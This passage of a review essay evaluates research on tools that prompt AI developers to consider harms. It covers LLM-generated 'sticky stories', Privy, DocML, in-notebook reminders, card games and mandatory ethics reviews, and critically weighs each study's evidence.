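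Nahar and colleagues wanted stories to have five qualities. This one is concrete, with a named person and events that a reader can picture. It is also severe, relevant to someone who builds maintenance software, and surprising, because few engineers would expect a repair schedule to discriminate against anyone. The fifth quality, diversity, applies to a set of stories, which should cover many kinds of people and harm.

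Nahar and colleagues hoped to create what adult-learning researchers call a disorienting dilemma, an experience that conflicts with a person's beliefs and makes them think again. For example, an engineer who believes fairness is only about race and gender has to either explain why David's case doesn't count or change her mind.

The central idea is plausible, since a schedule based on usage could easily neglect an elevator that few people use but one person depends on. The shareholder meeting and the social media post are there to make the story memorable and don't make it more plausible.

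### From a project description to two stories

When Nahar and colleagues used a single prompt, the stories were often generic and kept returning to race and gender. They built an eight-step process instead. The user describes the system, its purpose and an example of its use, and the process then works as follows:

1. The researchers have already chosen the types of harm, such as cultural misrepresentation and unequal access to opportunities.
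2. A language model lists stakeholders, including some the user would probably overlook. For a film recommendation system, these might include producers whose income depends on whether the system shows their films.
3. The model gives each stakeholder possible characteristics, such as age, gender and ethnicity.
4. It writes a story for every combination of harm and stakeholder, much as AHA! fills in a grid.
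5. It writes new stories, using the earlier ones as examples of what to avoid, so that the results are less predictable.
6. A program compares the stories' embeddings, sorts the stories into ten groups by similarity, and takes some from the five smallest groups, which should contain the most unusual ones.
7. The model rewrites these stories to make them more concrete and severe. A smaller model checks each one and can ask for up to three revisions.
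8. The model selects the two most severe stories that still have all five qualities.

The user can ask for up to three more. Generating the stories usually takes three or four minutes, so the tool starts while the user is still filling in earlier parts of the form.

With four types of harm and ten stakeholders, the fourth step would produce 40 stories. The user would see two of the most severe stories from the most unusual groups. These stories might show her something she had never considered, but they would be a poor guide to which harms are likely.

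### More surprising, less relevant

Nahar and colleagues compared 120 sticky stories with 120 plain ones, written for 15 applications such as voice assistants and email monitoring. The plain stories came from a single prompt and were about the same length, roughly 175 words. GPT-4o then judged which qualities each story had:

| Quality | Sticky stories | Plain stories |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 100% | 2% |
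| Severe | 99% | 68% |
| Surprising | 78% | 35% |
| Relevant | 89% | 98% |

The sticky stories were less often relevant because some were so dramatic that they were hard to relate to the application. About one in nine sticky stories was irrelevant, compared with one in 50 plain stories. This is a problem with non-champions, because an irrelevant story supports what they already believe.

GPT-4o wrote both kinds of story and also rated them, so its ratings need some outside check. One researcher rated 30 more stories and mostly agreed with GPT-4o, except on severity (kappa = 0.48). GPT-4o tended to overrate the severity of plain stories, so the true gap in severity is probably wider. The very large gap in concreteness may be due in large part to how concreteness was defined, since the definition includes details such as named roles. The process deliberately added such details, while the plain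 prompt asked only for scenarios in which the application harmed someone.

### The experiment

In sessions of about an hour, the 29 participants filled in a version of Microsoft's impact assessment form for their own projects. They looked for harms from the unfair allocation of resources and opportunities, and from output that stereotypes, demeans or erases people, along with possible remedies. The researchers randomised which type of harm came first, and a participant might switch to the other after about half an hour.

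Everyone worked on the first area without stories and on the second with either two sticky stories or two plain ones. The published averages fit a group of 16 people with sticky stories and a group of 13 with plain ones:

| Average per person | Sticky group, first task | Sticky group, with stories | Plain group, first task | Plain group, with stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent | 5.4 | 16.6 | 7.5 | 8.3 |
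| Harms listed | 1.31 | 2.31 | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Categories of harm | 0.81 | 1.38 new | 1.23 | 0.31 new |

In total, the 16 people with sticky stories added 22 categories that they had not mentioned in the first task, while the 13 with plain stories added four. On average, people with sticky stories also spent twice as long on the second task. Both differences remained statistically significant after Nahar and colleagues adjusted for each person's first task, experience and prior interest in responsible AI. The averages don't support the claim in their introduction that sticky stories led people to spend ten times more time.

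The sticky group happened to name fewer categories in the first task, which left its members more to find in the second. Over both tasks, they named an average of 2.19 categories (0.81 + 1.38), compared with 1.54 in the plain group (1.23 + 0.31). This difference of 0.65 is smaller than the difference of 1.07 in new categories alone.

Participants always did the task without stories first, so practice, tiredness or the change of topic could have affected their results on the second task. These factors would have affected both groups, so the comparison between sticky and plain stories is still fairly convincing. But the experiment can't show how much better either kind of story is than no story.

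It also doesn't show that sticky stories work better than AHA! or Farsight. Both tools work through a list of stakeholders, while Nahar and colleagues generated their plain stories from one simple prompt, though they describe those stories as similar to existing methods.

Time is a rough measure of engagement. People may take longer because they are confused, and these participants were thinking aloud, so a dramatic story gave them more to talk about. They could also ask for extra stories. One participant read five stories and spent 31 minutes on the second task, compared with seven minutes on the first. The two kinds of story were about the same length, so reading two should have taken each group about the same time.

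The transcripts suggest that people thought harder about the sticky stories. Only readers of sticky stories questioned their own assumptions or considered the problem from several points of view. Some readers of plain stories skimmed them, and one asked, "So can I just copy and paste it?" Nahar and colleagues also counted expressions of surprise as a sign of reflection. Fifteen of the 17 people who expressed surprise or enthusiasm had sticky stories, but this is weaker evidence of reflection because the researchers had designed those stories to be surprising.

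The experiment measured how many harms people listed and how varied those harms were, but not whether they were likely or serious. A participant could have spent ten extra minutes on an important problem or a far-fetched one.

### Who responded to the stories

Nahar and colleagues sorted the participants into five profiles:

| Profile | People | Attitude before the stories | Response to sticky stories |
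|---|---|---|---|
| Resistors | 2 | Dismissed responsible AI as hype or irrelevant | Recognised risks they had overlooked |
| Indifferents | 6 | Called it important but did little about it | Became curious and made specific plans |
| Followers | 7 | Did what their employers required | Went beyond routine answers |
| Learners | 9 | Knew little about it | Noticed gaps in their knowledge |
| Champions | 5 | Already promoted it | Much the same as with plain stories |

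One resistant participant worked on software that generates code. The participant said of responsible AI, "I don't really believe in it, to be honest," then spent two minutes on the first task and listed no harms. The participant called a sticky story "very implausible", but then acknowledged that such software could work less well on code whose authors do not use English. By the end, the participant accepted that some of what had seemed to be "just tool issues" could count as responsible AI.

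In this case, the story worked even though its reader didn't believe it. But both resistors had sticky stories, so we can't know how they would have responded to plain ones. One researcher assigned the profiles after reviewing session notes and logs, so they are useful descriptions but weak evidence of separate types of people.

The champions were already willing to work through the task, which may explain why the kind of story mattered less to them. If this holds in larger groups, a study that recruits enthusiasts could miss much of the benefit of sticky stories and exaggerate how useful an ordinary list of harms is to everyone else.

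Nahar and colleagues suspect that different qualities of a story matter to different people. For example, severe stories might work best for followers and surprising ones for indifferents. The experiment can't test this because the sticky stories combined all the qualities. A gentler story might have worked just as well if it had been surprising and relevant.

### Two months later

Nahar and colleagues sent their follow-up survey to all 29 participants, and nine replied. An earlier draft of the paper lists only 25 people contacted, because four had not yet reached the two-month point.

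All six respondents from the sticky group described changes. One recruited a more diverse group of people for data collection. Others introduced expert review, stricter checks on data labels, or explanations and ways for users to give feedback. One team updated its terms and conditions to describe its safeguards. The resistor who worked on code generation reported safety checks on training data and several layers of filters.

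The three replies from the plain group were less specific. One person intended to "use AI more responsibly", one had changed nothing, and one had plans but had so far only told a responsible-AI team about ideas from the session.

The contrast is encouraging, but it can't show that the stories caused the changes. People who had made changes were probably more likely to reply. If the 20 people who did not reply had changed nothing, 6 of 16 people would have acted after sticky stories and none of 13 after plain ones. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time. But if two of the ten people in the plain group who did not reply had made similar changes, the split would be 6 of 16 against 2 of 13, and chance would produce one at least that uneven about a quarter of the time.

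The replies are also self-reported, and the respondents knew the researchers were interested in responsible AI. Many of the changes are ordinary good engineering that a team might have made within two months anyway. Better labels can reduce bias, but so can many other things a team does to make its model more accurate. Updated terms and conditions may describe a safeguard without protecting anyone.

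### Do warnings need drama?

Vivid stories could make people worry about the wrong harms. Nahar and colleagues discuss this objection themselves and cite researchers who see ethical work as mostly quiet and routine. Many harms from AI build up slowly and would make dull stories. A designer who has just read about a man trapped in an elevator may give less thought to a small, constant disadvantage that affects thousands of people.

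Nahar and colleagues reply that people in busy workplaces have little attention to spare, and that they notice and remember vivid events more easily. They recommend starting the conversation with a dramatic story and following it with a calmer, more detailed analysis. They don't recommend a regular supply of such stories, because people would probably grow numb to them.

This is a reasonable case for using one or two stories with someone who would otherwise ignore the subject, as long as the calmer analysis also happens. Nahar and colleagues chose severe stories partly because people judge a risk by how it makes them feel, but the same tendency can make an unlikely disaster seem more urgent than a common problem. Their process strengthens this effect by favouring unusual stories and then choosing the most severe.

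Suppose the teacher reads a story in which her essay tutor leaks a pupil's account of his father's illness and the local newspaper prints it. She might sensibly remove names from the essays but never check whether the tutor's comments are equally useful to all pupils. A story could instead follow a pupil learning English who spends a year correcting her spelling, because the tutor rarely comments on her arguments, and then does badly in an exam. This story would still be vivid, and it would draw on a pattern that Tan and colleagues measured. Stories based on documented problems would keep much of the emotional force and give readers better reasons to take them seriously.

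Nahar and colleagues also warn that a language model may repeat stereotypes or leave out less visible groups when it chooses victims. They recommend that affected communities help select the stories, because varying the stakeholders and their characteristics only partly helps.

### Help with remedies

Someone who cares about a harm still has to work out what to do about it. The best evidence on helping people do this comes from Lee and colleagues' test of Privy. Privy first has GPT-4.1 generate three features that could reduce a privacy risk. One makes users aware of the risk, one gives them a reason to deal with it, and one gives them the means. Privy then turns the three ideas into open questions and shows only the questions to the person using Privy.

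Some people would rather get suggestions than questions. A practitioner who tried an early version wanted suggested next steps and said, "I don't have to follow them, but at least I have better ideas". Questions are better suited to people who are interested and have time. Others could easily leave a question unanswered, while a specific suggestion such as "delete each essay after a week" takes little effort to adopt.

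The experiment doesn't settle which works better, because both versions of Privy asked questions. The better plans people wrote with GPT-4.1 were also only intentions, written in about 15 minutes for imaginary products. Tang and colleagues' RiskLens does suggest remedies, but its users only revised diagrams of how they would assess a product.

### Reminders in the software

A reminder can also appear while someone is working, as Farsight's warnings do. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* with model cards, short documents that describe what a trained model is for, how well it works and what ethical issues its makers considered. Their tool, DocML, adds a panel to a computational notebook with a heading for each section of the card. It offers explanations and examples, and points out any empty sections when the user tries to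 export the card.

Sixteen people with experience of notebooks chose between two models, built a third and updated a model card. Eight of them used DocML, and three of those eight wrote about ethical considerations, compared with none of the other eight. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five, so the result is only suggestive.

Unlike the Privy experiment, this one recorded people doing something without being directly told to look for harms, but they only added text. Two of the three noted that the model used race and ethnicity, and the third discussed sensitive data and the possible effects on two groups. Writing this down could help someone later decide whether to use the model, but it doesn't make the model fairer.

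DocML did not help people find more mistakes either. Bhat and colleagues put three errors in the model card. With DocML, seven people corrected one error and one corrected two. Without it, six corrected one and two corrected two. A list of headings can remind someone to write a missing section without making them read the existing ones more carefully.

Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that the laboratory was a poor place to study reminders, because they had just told both groups about model cards. They could not observe whether people would keep responding to the panel over months of ordinary work. Nahar and colleagues cite research suggesting that such nudges often increase activity at first without changing people's habits.

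Reminders could be harder to ignore if they responded to what a person was doing. *JupyterLab in Retrograde* (Harrison, Bryson and colleagues, 2024) describes an extension that analyses a data scientist's code as she works. It notifies her about decisions involving legally protected characteristics such as race, data that could stand in for them, missing data, and differences in how well a model works across groups. A similar tool for prompts could show nothing while the teacher adjusted the tutor's tone, then warn her when she added a pupil's background or asked for a grade.

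### Games

Games can make it easier for people to discuss harms they would avoid mentioning at work. In *Power and Play* (2024), Widder and colleagues had a group of activists and three teams from two companies play a card game about what could go wrong with AI. They then interviewed the players about how the game differed from discussions at work.

At work, people often limited themselves to problems they thought their team could solve. One participant enjoyed thinking about dystopian science fiction but would not mention it in an official ethics assessment. Another said that when someone raised the climate impact of language models, the concern fell "on deaf ears". Players felt freer in the game. One pointed out that "your boss isn't here", and another was more comfortable because nothing they said would affect their pay.

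People could speak openly in the game because nothing depended on the conversation, but for the same reason nobody had to act on it. Widder and colleagues doubt that discussing hypothetical situations in a game can do much to change real products.

The study is good evidence about how people talk and what makes them hold back. It did not measure changes to products, and four groups are too few to show how other teams would respond. A game might still be useful before a decision-making meeting, especially if someone records the concerns without names and brings them along.

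### Mandatory review

Stories, reminders and games all depend on people choosing to take them seriously. A mandatory review gives people another reason to engage, because they must complete it to get something they want. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, tested such a review at Stanford University on researchers applying for AI grants. Applicants had to write about a page on how their project could harm society and how they would reduce the risks. A panel from several disciplines commented on each proposal the funder wanted to support, and the researchers received no money until the process was complete.

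One project planned to build AI tutors for schools. The panel asked whether the tutors would replace teachers and whether the data would include pupils from different backgrounds. It also pointed out that a tutor designed to keep pupils studying might concentrate on those who were already likely to stay. The researchers made three specific commitments: to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present, test them with diverse groups, and work with specialists in educational equity.

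The review covered 41 proposals in its first year. In a survey afterwards, 58% of respondents said it had influenced the design of their research. Among those the panel had asked to respond to its concerns, the figure was 67%. In interviews, four of 16 researchers could name something specific they had changed. One was considering making privacy the main subject of the project. Six others said it was too early in their projects to tell. Another said the review could have made a difference, but the team had already collected the data.

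Among the survey respondents whom the panel had not asked for a reply, 37% said they would go through the process again only if required. The requirement therefore reached some people a voluntary tool would probably have missed. The prospect of review also affected what people did beforehand. One researcher described spending two hours thinking of ways to misuse the team's technology because "we don't want to be embarrassed".

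These results are self-reported. Some applicants had chosen the grant programme because of the review, so they may have been unusually receptive. The survey also can't show whether teams kept their commitments after they received the money.

Mandatory ethics sections in research papers have a similar purpose but much less influence over the work. *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, a 2026 study of ethics practices at security and privacy conferences, reports that more than half of interviewees said these sections helped them reflect on their research. One interviewee argued that the worst ethical problems come from papers whose authors "don't realize that ethics is applicable". This is a strong argument for a requirement, because such authors would not write an ethics section voluntarily. But some of the sections were vague, and researchers can reflect on their work without changing it.

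The best evidence on behaviour comes from Nishi and colleagues, who found that only 17% of the resubmitted papers they studied had relevant changes to the research itself. To find out why, they read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them from the next version after a rejection. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so there was a good chance that the next group would not raise it.

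Researchers may have described larger effects from the Stanford review because it came before much of the work and funding depended on it. But the percentages are not comparable, because Bernstein and colleagues asked people about their own projects, while Nishi and colleagues checked the papers.

Nishi and colleagues recommend reviewing projects earlier and requiring authors to disclose previous ethical concerns when they resubmit a paper. A company could apply the disclosure rule to its products. If a designer raised a concern about the essay tutor's grades and the team released it anyway, the concern would stay on record, and the team would have to address it before releasing the next version. Someone would also need the authority to delay that release if the team had done nothing.
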